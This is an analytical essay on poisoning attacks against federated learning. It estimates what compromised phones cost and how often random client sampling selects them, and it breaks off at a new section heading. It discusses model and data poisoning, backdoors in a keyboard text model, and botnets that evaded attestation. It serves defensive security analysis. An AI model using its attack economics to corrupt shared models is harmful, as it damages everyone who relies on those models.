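# The Cost of Compromising Real Clients in Federated Learning, and How Client Sampling Limits Attacks That Rely on Them

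## How federated learning works and why its security may depend on sampling

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people and institutions who hold it. A central server sends out the current model, the participants train it further on their own data, and the server merges what they send back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, since the photos people take and the messages they type are useful training data and also very private. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice classifier among the products that use federated learning, and describes proposals for hospitals, reinsurers and drug makers.

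The participants, or clients, are also a weak point. The server cannot see a client's data, so it has little way to tell whether the client computed its contribution honestly. Anyone who controls some of the clients can therefore try to corrupt the model that all the others will use. The damage they can do depends on how many clients they control and how often the server picks them.

### One training round

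Training runs in rounds. Write N for the total number of clients and n for the number whose work the server combines in one round. Those n clients are the cohort, and n/N is the participation rate. A typical round goes like this:

1. The server draws a random cohort from the clients available at that moment. A phone usually checks in only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends each of them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters), together with a training program.
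3. Each client trains the model on its own data for a few passes and ends up with slightly different parameters.
4. Each client sends back its update, meaning the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received. The server may drop stragglers once enough clients have reported.
5. The server combines the updates, applies the result to the shared model, and starts again with a fresh cohort.

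The usual way of combining updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced along with the name. In the notation of updates it is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{d_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} d_j}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the shared model in round t, $S_t$ is the cohort, $\Delta_k$ is the update from client k, and $d_k$ is that client's number of training examples. The server learning rate η sets how far the model moves. With η = 1, the new model is the average of the clients' own models, weighted by $d_k$.

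For phones, Avent and colleagues give rough figures of a million to ten billion devices in the population, 50 to 5,000 devices in a round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) suggests ten million users or more, with 100 to 1,000 in each round. Even a round of 1,000 would include only one in ten thousand of ten million phones, and a given phone will probably help train a given model at most once.

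McMahan and colleagues sampled only a few clients in each round for efficiency, because their experiments showed diminishing returns from adding more. They treated corrupted updates as outside the scope of their work, so any protection that sampling gives against attackers is a side effect.

### Phones and institutions

All of this describes a cross-device federation, which consists of thousands to billions of personal devices. In a cross-silo federation, the clients are between two and about a hundred institutions, such as banks or hospitals. They are nearly always online, the server can identify each one, and they can take part repeatedly. A cross-device server typically has no lasting identifier for a client, so it cannot easily keep a record of which clients have misbehaved.

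The main difference for security is that a cross-silo server usually skips the sampling. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes n as far smaller than N among phones and equal to N among institutions. An attacker inside one hospital's systems would take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues still think such an attack is unlikely, because the institutions have signed contracts, professionals maintain their software, and a participant who cheats risks criminal liability. An argument from sampling can therefore apply only to cross-device federations.

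### What an attacker can do

Attacks on training are called poisoning attacks, and they differ in how much of the client the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the client's training data, for example by swapping the labels on its images, while the client's software runs as intended. In model poisoning, the attacker also controls the software and replaces the client's update with their own.

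Model poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, because bad data can do harm only through the update it produces, and a model poisoner could always send that same update. A model poisoner can also send updates that no data could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No training data will make uncompromised software report a gradient of 50 there, but a model poisoner can send 50. However, model poisoning requires breaking into the device, whereas data poisoning may require only influence over what the device records, so an attacker can probably reach many more clients with data poisoning.

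Attackers also have different goals. In an untargeted attack, they try to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. In a backdoor attack, they try to make the model fail on chosen inputs and work normally on the rest. Sun and colleagues give the example of a text model that suggests a particular restaurant whenever someone types "my favorite restaurant is". Avent and colleagues note that a backdoor attack may need fewer malicious clients than an untargeted one because its goal is narrower, and that a single poisoned update has sometimes been enough.

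Researchers disagree somewhat over which kind is harder to notice. Sun and colleagues consider untargeted attacks easier to detect because overall performance drops. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a small drop would go unnoticed. If a model could have reached 85% accuracy and an attacker keeps it between 78% and 82%, the company has no benchmark against which to detect the loss. Both can be right, depending on the size of the drop. Shejwalkar and colleagues chose to study untargeted attacks partly for this reason, and their conclusions do not necessarily apply to backdoors.

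### Ways of combining the updates

The harm a bad update does depends on the rule the server uses in step 5. Suppose four honest clients in a cohort of five send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 for one parameter, and the fifth client, an attacker, sends −100. The honest clients' average is about 1.08.

Plain averaging, which is FedAvg with no defence added, gives −19.1. One client has dragged the result far outside anything the honest clients proposed.

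Norm bounding (also called norm clipping) scales down any update whose length, or norm, exceeds a set limit, then averages the updates as usual. With a limit of 1.5, the attacker's −100 shrinks to −1.5 and the average comes out at 0.56. The attacker's update still moves the average in the wrong direction, but the limit caps its size.

The median and the trimmed mean are robust aggregation rules, which means they limit the effect of outliers. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines both for each parameter separately. The median is the middle value, here 1.0. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the largest and of the smallest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.97 here when one value is discarded from each end.

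Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proposed Krum, which treats each update as a whole, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. If the server expects up to f malicious clients in a cohort of n, it sums the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest total. In the example, that update is again 1.0. Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so malicious clients must be a minority of the cohort. A variant, Multi-Krum, picks several updates this way and averages them.

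Some of these rules reduce accuracy or slow the server even when nobody attacks. In a simulated federation of 1,000 clients using CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Shejwalkar and colleagues report 86.6% accuracy each for plain averaging, norm bounding and the trimmed mean. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, the median 84.2%, and Krum, which keeps only one update, 46.9%. Krum and Multi-Krum are also slow because the server has to compare every pair of updates, and a cohort of 5,000 has about 12.5 million pairs. Norm bounding takes hardly more computation than averaging. An operator therefore has good reason to ask whether the elaborate rules are necessary.

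### The argument from cost and sampling

Much of the research on robust rules starts from a proof by Blanchard and colleagues that if the server takes any fixed weighted sum of the updates, one malicious client can make the sum equal any vector the attacker chooses. The attacker subtracts the other clients' contributions from the desired total and sends the remainder, divided by the malicious client's weight. The proof assumes that the attacker can see everyone else's updates, which is a deliberate worst-case assumption. It also assumes that the malicious client takes part in the round.

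Later work kept the worst-case assumptions and also gave the attacker many clients. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the leading attack papers assumed that up to 25% of clients were compromised, meaning that an attacker controlled genuine clients with real users and real data. Papers on defences assumed up to 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% of its clients would be 250 million Android phones. The simulated federations were also small, with 50 to 100 clients, and every client took part in every round. If 20% of 50 clients are compromised, all ten compromised clients take part in every round.

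Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that no deployed cross-device system looks like this. They estimated that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. In a system of a billion phones, that would still be a million devices for data poisoning and 100,000 for model poisoning. Five years later, in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of attacks that need 20% to 50% of clients or a guaranteed place in each round.

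The argument that large federations are safe has three premises. Cao and Gong (2022) state them most explicitly in *MPAF*, though they do so to dispute the conclusion.

The premise is that taking over real clients is expensive, so an attacker can afford to compromise only a very small fraction of them, q = m/N, where m is the number of clients the attacker controls and N is the total number. To poison a model through real phones, the attacker must break into each one, or pay someone who already has, and then keep that access without being detected.

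The sampling premise is that when q is very small and the server draws a small random cohort from an enormous population, most rounds contain no compromised client. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the "inherent robustness" they found to this. They can therefore accept Blanchard's proof but reject the lesson people drew from it, because a client can dictate the average only in rounds that include it.

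Sooner or later, the server selects a compromised client and aggregates its update, an event that can be called an appearance. The recovery premise is that honest updates in the following rounds undo the harm.

Cao and Gong attribute all three to Shejwalkar and colleagues, but the 2021 paper supports the third less well than the other two. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that the impact of an attacker who corrupts the data once, before training begins, "may quickly fade away". But they also write that under plain averaging, a model poisoner prevents any further learning as soon as the server selects one compromised client, because nothing stops that client from sending an enormous update. If that is right, honest clients cannot then repair the model. Recovery seems much more plausible if the server limits the size of updates or the attacker can only corrupt the data.

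The weaker version of the conclusion is that large cross-device federations withstand untargeted attacks when the server uses a defence that takes little computation, such as norm bounding, and that more elaborate aggregation rules add little. The stronger version is that even plain averaging reaches high accuracy when a realistic fraction of clients is compromised. The weaker version can hold even if the server occasionally samples compromised clients. Against model poisoning, the stronger version seems to hold only if the server almost never samples them over hundreds or thousands of rounds.

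Many operators may be relying on the stronger version without having chosen it. Chen and colleagues survey fourteen federated-learning platforms and simulators, and eleven of them list no robust aggregation rule. But twelve offer differential privacy, which adds noise to hide any one person's contribution. This normally involves clipping updates first, so most of them could probably add norm bounding easily.

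Cao and Gong have two objections. The first is that the cost premise fails if an attacker can register fake clients, with no real user behind them, instead of breaking into genuine ones. The second applies even when every client is genuine. They write that security is about the worst case, and that if the server selects a compromised client near the end of training, no rounds remain to repair the damage. They concede that this is improbable when q is small but hold that it still "invalidates the robustness of FedAvg".

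That seems too strong a verdict on deployed systems. The 2021 argument is about odds, and an operator can reasonably accept a small chance of a spoiled training run, especially as a new model normally goes through quality checks and a staged release before most users see it. A model wrecked in its last round would probably fail those checks, setting the operator back a few days of training. The objection is stronger when the damage is slight enough to pass the checks, which is the kind that worried Shejwalkar and colleagues.

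## What it costs to control a real client

Sampling keeps an attacker out of most rounds only if the attacker holds a very small share of the clients, and the main reason to expect a small share is cost. The published case for this is short. Shejwalkar and colleagues make it in a single paragraph with a single price in it, and later papers mostly cite them. Chen and colleagues, for instance, repeated in 2026 that the cost of running a botnet of compromised clients is "non-trivial" and gave no new figures. (A botnet is a set of infected devices that one operator controls remotely.)

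### Getting in, staying hidden and keeping up

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe three ways to acquire clients. The attacker could buy physical devices for about $25 each and root them, which removes the restrictions that stop an owner from altering protected software. They could pay for access to someone else's botnet, as long as it is large, undetected and open to remote administration. Or they could build a new botnet by compromising a popular app or a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made component that many developers put into their apps, and then use unpatched security holes to keep access to the devices.

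A phone bought for this purpose falls somewhere between a compromised client and a fake one, because the hardware is genuine but holds no real user's data. The $25 covers only the hardware. The attacker also has to root, power and connect thousands of phones.

However the attacker gets in, they then have to avoid detection. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention anti-malware services, such as the Play Protect scanner on Android phones, and anti-abuse services, such as SafetyNet, which Google offered for attestation. In attestation, a device proves to the server that its hardware and software are genuine. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) explains that Google used attestation to keep out other devices because it wanted phones to take part anonymously and so could not ask users to log in. The paper credits attestation with "some protection" against compromised devices.

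A model poisoner has to change the phone's software. Attestation inspects that software, so the attacker must defeat the check as well as the phone's own security. A data poisoner leaves the software alone, so the phone would normally pass attestation even though its data is corrupted.

The last cost Shejwalkar and colleagues list is maintenance. They expect a model poisoner to need skilled engineers to update the malicious code as the target app changes and to reverse-engineer training tasks that change often, but they don't estimate the cost. Unlike the other costs, this one hardly depends on the number of devices, because the same code can run on a hundred phones or a hundred thousand. The maintenance cost per device is therefore highest in small attacks.

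*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) adds the cost of coordinating compromised devices. Many published attacks need these devices to prepare their updates together, so the devices must communicate constantly even though they come and go unpredictably, and firewalls may notice the traffic. The attacks often also need a command server, and losing it would end the attack. Mouri and colleagues argue that devices acting independently after infection would avoid these problems. They probably would, but a device that never hears from the attacker also can't receive new code when the app changes, so the attacker would lose some of the saving.

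### From $1 per device to $100 per client

The other published price is much lower. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) assume that an attacker can buy control of an infected device for $1. Their example is a federation of traffic cameras, and they assume that 1% of infected devices belong to the federation the attacker wants to poison. They also assume that the botnet's owner does not know which apps the devices run, so the buyer cannot ask for the right ones. The attacker therefore has to buy about 10,000 devices for $10,000 to get 100 malicious clients, which works out to $100 per usable client.

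More generally, if an infected device costs c and a share s of the devices run the target app, a usable client costs c/s. Mozaffari and colleagues chose s = 1% only to make the example concrete, and they cite no market data for the $1 price of an infected device. The share would be very different for a traffic-camera program and a phone keyboard. Gboard is so widely installed that perhaps half of a batch of infected Android phones would have it, and then a usable client would cost $2. At $1 per infected device, renting is cheaper than buying $25 phones whenever s is above 4%.

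Here is what those prices imply for a federation of a billion phones, leaving out labour, upkeep and the cost of getting past attestation:

| Share of clients | Number of clients | Buying at $25 | Renting at $1, 1% run the app | Renting at $1, 50% run the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100,000 | $2.5 million | $10 million | $200,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | $25 million | $100 million | $2 million |
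| 25% | 250 million | $6.25 billion | $25 billion | $500 million |

The bottom row supports Shejwalkar and colleagues' complaint about earlier research. Few attackers could spend billions of dollars on attacking a keyboard model. The lowest figure in that row is misleading because it assumes an attacker could rent 500 million infected phones at $1 each. No one is known to have that many for rent, and trying to rent them all would raise the price.

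The upper rows are less reassuring, because a government or a large company could afford any of those sums. If such attackers cannot reach 0.1% of a billion phones, it is mainly because they cannot find enough suitable devices or keep them hidden, not because of the purchase price.

### Why controlling only the data is cheaper and weaker

A data poisoner does not need to root the phone, get past attestation or keep up with changes in the app's code, which saves money even on a phone the attacker owns. This is why Shejwalkar and colleagues set a ceiling of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning, ten times their 0.01% ceiling for model poisoning. Nobody seems to have published a price per client for data poisoning, so that ratio is the only estimate of how much easier it is than model poisoning.

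In return, a data poisoner gives up the ability to send arbitrary updates and to observe the training. The model that a phone uses day to day is separate from the one it is helping to train, so the attacker learns nothing about the training by trying out the app. A model poisoner can read the current shared model whenever the server selects one of their clients and adapt the next update to it, while a data poisoner normally has to corrupt the data before training starts and leave it unchanged.

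The amount of bad data each compromised client can use is also limited. A phone has little time and processing power in each round, so Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a compromised client can train on at most 100 times as much data as an average honest one. An operator can lower that limit by capping the number of examples each client uses.

### When an attack would pay

Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2023), in *Securing NextG Systems against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, treat poisoning as a game between an attacker and a server. The attacker chooses how many clients to poison, m, and pays a cost c for each. The server chooses how many clients to admit and pays for each of those. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker's payoff is

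$$U(m) = -\sum_{k} P(k \mid m)\,A_k \;-\; m\,c$$

where k is the number of poisoned clients among those admitted, P(k | m) is the probability of that number, and A_k is the model's accuracy when k poisoned clients take part. The minus sign in front of the sum is there because the attacker wants accuracy to be low. Adding A_0, the accuracy without any attack, does not change which m is best for a given number of admitted clients, and it makes the formula easier to read:

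$$\text{profit}(m) = \Big(A_0 - \sum_k P(k \mid m)\,A_k\Big) - m\,c$$

The attacker's profit is the expected damage minus m times the unit cost, where m is the number of poisoned clients. Poisoning one more client is worthwhile only if it adds more expected damage than it costs. If no value of m gives a positive profit, a rational attacker does not attack.

Sagduyu and colleagues then look for equilibria, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Their test case is a classifier of radio signals. The attacker's payoff rises with the number of clients and falls as the costs of attack and defence rise. With only two clients, however, higher costs did not reduce the attacker's payoff, because the clients' own costs had also risen, so they joined less often, which led to more attacks.

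The game is useful for the form of the decision and much less so for the numbers. Their server decides which clients to admit and does not draw a fresh cohort each round, so the finding that more clients help the attacker does not carry over to phones. The formula also subtracts a cost directly from an accuracy, which works only if someone has put both on the same scale. For a real attacker, it would look more like

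$$\text{profit}(m) = v\,D(m) - F - m\,(c + r)$$

Here D(m) is the expected accuracy loss in percentage points, v is what one lost point is worth to the attacker, F is the fixed cost of the engineers, and r is the opportunity cost per device, or what the attacker could have earned by using the device for something else.

If an attacker buys 100,000 phones at $25 each and lowers accuracy by two points, the attack pays only if each lost point is worth more than $1.25 million to them, even with F and r at zero. An ordinary criminal would probably struggle to make that much money from a slightly worse keyboard. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a competing service could benefit, which is possible, but the competitor would take a large legal risk. A backdoor might be worth more, since the attacker decides what it does.

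### Other uses of the same access

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider r important. A team with privileged access to many phones could steal passwords, commit advertising or bank fraud, or demand ransoms. If the team only wanted an app to misbehave, it could alter the app on the infected phones without interfering with the training.

Botnet operators' behavior is consistent with this. ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* reports that more than 96% of the commands sent by the operators of one network of hijacked TV boxes turned the boxes into proxies for resale. Such a proxy relays a paying customer's traffic so that it seems to come from an ordinary home. XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android devices that Google and several partners shut down in the autumn of 2026, made money in similar ways. *Industry Takedown of Botnet* (2026), by Plume, one of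 the partners, lists resold bandwidth, advertising fraud and further backdoors, as well as payments for installing apps in earlier versions. Neither account mentions federated learning, but that is weak evidence because investigators had no particular reason to look for it.

One problem with the argument from opportunity cost is that the uses do not exclude each other. A phone can relay traffic in the evening and still join a training round at night, so r might be close to zero. But if the poisoning exposes the botnet, the attacker loses the income from its other uses.

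Altering an app on infected phones harms only the owners of those phones, whereas a poisoned model goes out to everybody. Someone who wants to affect a billion people cannot get the same result by stealing passwords from 100,000. Opportunity cost should therefore deter people who want money much more than it deters a government or a competitor.

### Insiders and suppliers

Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could more plausibly control 10% or more of the clients through an insider at the app's developer than through a botnet. But somebody who can ship altered code to a quarter of all users can probably also reach the server and change the shared model directly, which no method of combining the clients' updates would prevent. Papers on poisoning normally assume an honest server, so they don't try to defend against this attacker.

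This is convincing for people inside the company that runs both the app and the server, but less so for suppliers. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that Google concluded a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had built the XCPE backdoor into its own products and sold access to criminals. Videostrong had system-level control of over a million devices but no reported control over Google's servers. The maker of a component in a popular app could be in a similar position. Suppliers are probably the most realistic route to a large share of genuine clients, although 1.3 million devices would be only 0.13% of a billion clients.

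### What it costs to take over an institution

An attacker who wants to poison updates in a cross-silo federation has to break into a bank or a hospital and stay there. Shejwalkar and colleagues contrast this with the large password thefts reported in the news. A thief can copy a database and leave, but a model poisoner must alter professionally maintained systems and keep them altered while training continues. Mouri and colleagues add that breaching several secure networks is extremely difficult, and that coordinated misbehaviour among so few participants would be easy to notice.

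All of this makes an institution far more expensive to compromise than a phone, but it does not necessarily make a given share of the federation more expensive. One hospital in a group of 50 is 2% of the clients. Controlling 2% of a billion phones would take 20 million phones, which would cost $500 million for the hardware alone. Breaking into one hospital is surely cheaper than that. The contracts and the threat of prosecution are a better argument for cross-silo safety than the cost of an attack.

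Data poisoning, by contrast, does not require breaking into an institution, because customers and patients supply its data and some of them could supply false records. However, the institution can inspect the data it receives, which the server in a phone federation cannot do, and the false records are mixed with those of many honest users.

### What the 0.1% and 0.01% ceilings rest on

Nobody measured these ceilings. Shejwalkar and colleagues took them from a document produced at a 2020 Google workshop on federated learning and from the 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, and they describe their ranges as coming from surveys and "discussion among FL experts". The team included Google researchers, so its estimates are informed, but it gives them only as orders of magnitude.

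Stating the limit as a percentage is also a problem, because an attacker pays per device. In a federation of a million phones, 0.01% is only 100 phones, which cost $2,500 at $25 each. The $2.5 million that buys 0.01% of a billion phones would buy 10% of that smaller federation. In a cross-device federation of 10,000 clients, a single $25 phone reaches the 0.01% limit. These ceilings may be about right for Gboard, but by the same cost reasoning, an attacker could afford to compromise a much larger fraction of the clients of a small company's app.

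Large botnets give another way to test the ceilings. If a botnet has B devices, and a share s of them run the target app and pass its checks, the compromised fraction is

$$q = \frac{sB}{N}$$

Since 2025, investigators have published several values of B that look alarming next to 0.01%. Nobody has published s.

BADBOX 2.0 is among the largest botnets. Google counted more than 10 million infected devices in *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025), while the FBI's public notice *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (June 2025) says "millions". Ten million is 1% of a billion, a hundred times the ceiling for model poisoning. But the FBI's examples are TV streaming boxes, projectors, car entertainment systems and digital picture frames, which are unlikely to help train a phone keyboard and would probably fail attestation too. Google told The Hacker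 News (2025) that none of the infected devices were Play Protect certified, and that it has no security test results for uncertified devices. For Gboard, s would therefore be close to zero.

XCPE is more worrying on that point because it infected certified devices. Mediasat's *Google accuses Videostrong of infecting 1.3 million TV boxes* (2026) explains that Videostrong disguised its code and loaded the malicious part only once the customer had first switched on the box, after Google's tests had ended. The backdoor then turned off Play Protect. According to DonanımHaber's *Cihazlar Türkiye’de de satılıyor! 1,3 milyon Android cihazı botnet ağına dönüştü*, the security company TrendAI found that the backdoor ran as a system app signed with the manufacturer's key. Attestation that checks whether a device is running the manufacturer's approved software might well have accepted these boxes, since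 the manufacturer had approved the backdoor. Google has since changed how it verifies the firmware of certified TV devices.

These were also mostly TV boxes, so they posed little danger to a phone federation. A federation of TV boxes would have been much more exposed. If it had ten million clients, including every XCPE device, Videostrong would have controlled 13% of them.

The best evidence about phones comes from IPIDEA, a Chinese proxy company whose network Google disrupted in January 2026. Jacobs reports in *Google dismantles massive proxy network* that it reached over nine million Android phones through more than 600 apps. IPIDEA paid app developers for each download to include its SDK, rather than breaking into phones one by one (The Hacker News, 2026). Nine million phones would be 0.9% of a billion, nine times the ceiling for data poisoning and ninety times the ceiling for model poisoning.

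So a single company did get code onto enough ordinary phones to exceed both ceilings, but that code could not do what a model poisoner needs. It used permissions that Android grants to ordinary apps, which are enough to relay traffic. Android keeps apps separate, so a component inside a free game cannot rewrite a keyboard's updates unless the attacker also exploits a security hole on each phone. The component also doesn't control what people type into the keyboard. IPIDEA shows that the first step of Shejwalkar and colleagues' SDK route is affordable at scale, but not on how many phones the second step would succeed. Much of that obstacle would disappear if the compromised component were part of the target app itself.

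These cases also suggest that detection is too slow to deter attackers much. Videostrong's malware shipped on many device models for years before Google acted. A training run on phones takes one to ten days, so an attacker who needs the devices only that long has a good chance of finishing before being detected.

There is no good evidence that prices have changed. The market for access is clearly active. The FBI notice says that criminals sell access to BADBOX 2.0 devices or give it away, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) describes proxy operators buying capacity from competitors after losing their own devices. A Google official quoted in Plume's statement said that takedowns raise criminals' costs. That is plausible, but none of these sources gives a price per device before or after a takedown. Proxy networks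 also usually sell the use of an internet address, which is worth less to a model poisoner than control of the software. The $25 figure from 2021 and the $1 figure from 2024 are still the ones to work with, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

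## How often a compromised client is selected

An attacker with $25,000 can buy 1,000 phones at $25 each. How much those phones can affect a model depends partly on how often the server picks one of them. This is easy to calculate if the server picks clients uniformly at random, so that each has the same chance in every round. Real servers only approximate this, since phones that are often charging and online get picked more, but most of the literature assumes it, and this section starts there.

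### One round

Let m of the N clients be compromised, and let X be the number of them that end up in a cohort of n. X follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement from a population with two kinds of members. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, write it out for this case:

$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{m}{x}\binom{N-m}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

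The denominator counts all possible cohorts, and the numerator counts those with exactly x compromised clients. The mean number of compromised clients in a cohort is nm/N, or nq.

To find the chance of at least one compromised client, it is easiest to start with the chance of none. The first client drawn is honest with probability (N − m)/N, the second with probability (N − m − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for n draws. If n is much smaller than N, these factors hardly change from one draw to the next, and each is about 1 − q. So

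$$P(X \ge 1) = 1 - \prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{N-m-i}{N-i} \approx 1-(1-q)^n$$

Take a federation of ten million clients in which the attacker controls 1,000, or 0.01%, which is the ceiling Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. With a cohort of 100, the mean is 0.01 and about 1% of rounds contain a compromised client. With a cohort of 1,000, the mean is 0.1 and the share of rounds is 9.5%. (It falls slightly short of 10% because a few rounds contain two or more.)

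Laboratory experiments are usually very different. Gabrielli and colleagues give an example in which five of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects 20 clients per round. Each round then includes one malicious client on average, and 68% of rounds include at least one. (The approximation gives 64% here, because 20 out of 100 is too large a sample for it to be accurate.) In their main experiments, which are harsher still, the server uses all 100 clients in every round, and at least 20 of them are malicious whenever there is an attack.

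Cross-silo federations also use every client in each round. With n = N there is only one possible cohort, so X always equals m and sampling gives no protection.

Among phones, the answer depends heavily on the cohort size. This is the share of rounds with at least one compromised client:

| Cohort size | 0.01% compromised | 0.1% compromised | 1% compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
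| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 6,500 | 48% | 99.85% | over 99.9% |

The top row is the largest cohort that Shejwalkar and colleagues report using in their cross-device simulations. The bottom row is the minimum cohort that Google set for training Gboard's language models, according to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Shejwalkar and colleagues' explanation that many rounds are clean holds throughout the top row. In the bottom row, only about half the rounds would be clean at their ceiling for model poisoning. At their 0.1% ceiling for data poisoning, the explanation is false because almost every round would contain several compromised clients.

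Gboard may still be hard to poison. If 0.1% of clients were compromised, an average cohort of 6,500 would include about 6.5 of them, so their updates might well have little effect on the average. The protection would then come from dilution, and the argument about clean rounds would no longer apply.

### A whole training run

Over T rounds, the expected number of appearances is Tnm/N. If the draws in different rounds are independent, the chance of at least one appearance in the whole run is

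$$1-(1-q)^{nT}$$

Over 2,000 rounds, the same 1,000 compromised clients out of ten million will be selected an average of about 20 times in total with a cohort of 100, and about 200 times with a cohort of 1,000. When the average is 20, the actual number will usually fall between 12 and 29. The chance that no compromised client is ever selected is about two in a billion with the smaller cohort and far lower with the larger one.

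So 99% of rounds can be clean even when the whole run has practically no chance of being clean. More than half of rounds are clean as long as nq is below about 0.69, but a run is more likely than not to be clean only if Tnq is below about 0.69, which is T times as strict. With a cohort of 1,000 and a run of 2,000 rounds, the attacker meets the stricter condition only by controlling no more than three of the ten million clients.

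If the attackers instead control ten phones, which cost $250 in total, they can expect to be selected twice with a cohort of 1,000, and the chance of never being selected is 13.5%. With a cohort of 100, that chance rises to 82%, so the phones would probably never be selected.

These figures are for a server that can pick the same phone again in a later round. If it never reused a phone, the whole run would amount to a single draw of nT clients, and the count would again be hypergeometric, with nT in place of n. *FedLNS* (2026) uses similar reasoning for a defence that stores a signature for each client it has seen. Given the number of different clients in the store, the number of malicious ones is hypergeometric. Reuse makes little difference for the attacker with ten phones. Without it, a cohort of 1,000 over 2,000 rounds would include a fifth of the population, so the chance of no appearances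 would be about 0.8 to the tenth power, or 10.7%, and the expected number would still be two.

The assumption that rounds are independent is less safe. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, compound a risk over many rounds in the same way, though they count cohorts with too many malicious clients for the aggregation rule. They warn that the formula may fail where participation is correlated over time, as with satellites that come into view on a schedule. Phones that charge overnight are a similar case. If all the attacker's phones are in one time zone, their appearances will probably bunch together. Bunching by itself doesn't change the average number of appearances, but it makes both long stretches without a compromised client and rounds with several of them more common.

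### Cohort size and participation rate

The sampling premise is that most rounds include no compromised clients because each round uses only a tiny share of all clients. Whether this follows depends on what we hold fixed about the attacker.

If the attacker controls a fixed fraction q of clients, the chance that a cohort of n clients contains no compromised client is about (1 − q)^n, which does not depend on the total number of clients, N. When q is 0.01%, a cohort of 1,000 has a 9.5% chance of containing a compromised client whether the federation has ten million clients or a billion, even though the participation rate is 100 times lower in the larger federation.

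If the attacker controls a fixed number of devices, how often at least one is selected depends on the participation rate. Each device has a chance n/N of being in a given cohort, so the chance that a round includes none of the attacker's m devices is about (1 − n/N)^m. An attacker with 1,000 phones appears in 9.5% of rounds in a federation of ten million devices, but in only 0.1% of rounds in a federation of a billion.

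Both expressions approximate the same probability, and which one to use depends on the attacker. Someone who buys or rents devices has a budget, which fixes m, so a larger federation is safer. Someone who supplies a component for the target app, or a manufacturer with a backdoor in its phones, may reach the same share of users however many there are, in which case a larger federation is no safer.

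The figures that Xu and colleagues published for Gboard make the difference concrete. Google does not train one keyboard model on a billion phones. It trains a separate model for each combination of language and country, and the estimated populations run from 0.8 million to 16.6 million devices. The cohort target was 6,500 for all of them. On the assumption of uniform selection, three of the populations compare as follows:

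| Gboard model | Estimated devices | Devices in 0.01% | Rounds with a compromised client at 0.01% | Rounds with a compromised client if the attacker has 100 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 83 | 48% | 54% |
| Spanish, Mexico | 9.96 million | 996 | 48% | 6.3% |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 1,660 | 48% | 3.8% |

Every value in the fixed-fraction column is the same, but the values in the column for 100 devices vary by a factor of 14, and the small population is the most exposed. An attacker would still need phones that the server counts as Portuguese, which may be easy with phones they own and harder with a random batch of infected ones.

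The Mexican model is close to the worked example in population and in number of rounds (1,980). But its cohort was larger, so the run filled at least 12.9 million places, or about 1.3 for every device in the population. In 2019, Avent and colleagues expected that a phone would probably take part in a task only once. By Xu and colleagues' accounting, one phone could take part up to five times in the Mexican run and up to eight in the Portuguese one.

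Servers use large cohorts for privacy, because having more clients in a round lets them add more of the noise that differential privacy requires without hurting the model. Xu and colleagues compared cohorts of 500 and 6,500 with noise scaled to match, found similar or slightly better accuracy at 6,500, and chose the larger size for its stronger privacy guarantee. If 0.01% of clients are compromised, the larger cohort raises the share of rounds with a compromised client from 4.9% to 48%. It also shrinks each client's share of the average by a factor of 13, so it isn't obviously bad for security. With 1% of clients compromised, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that varying the cohort size had no noticeable effect, except on model poisoning attacks against plain averaging, which grew stronger when compromised clients were selected more often.

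### Collecting the data before training

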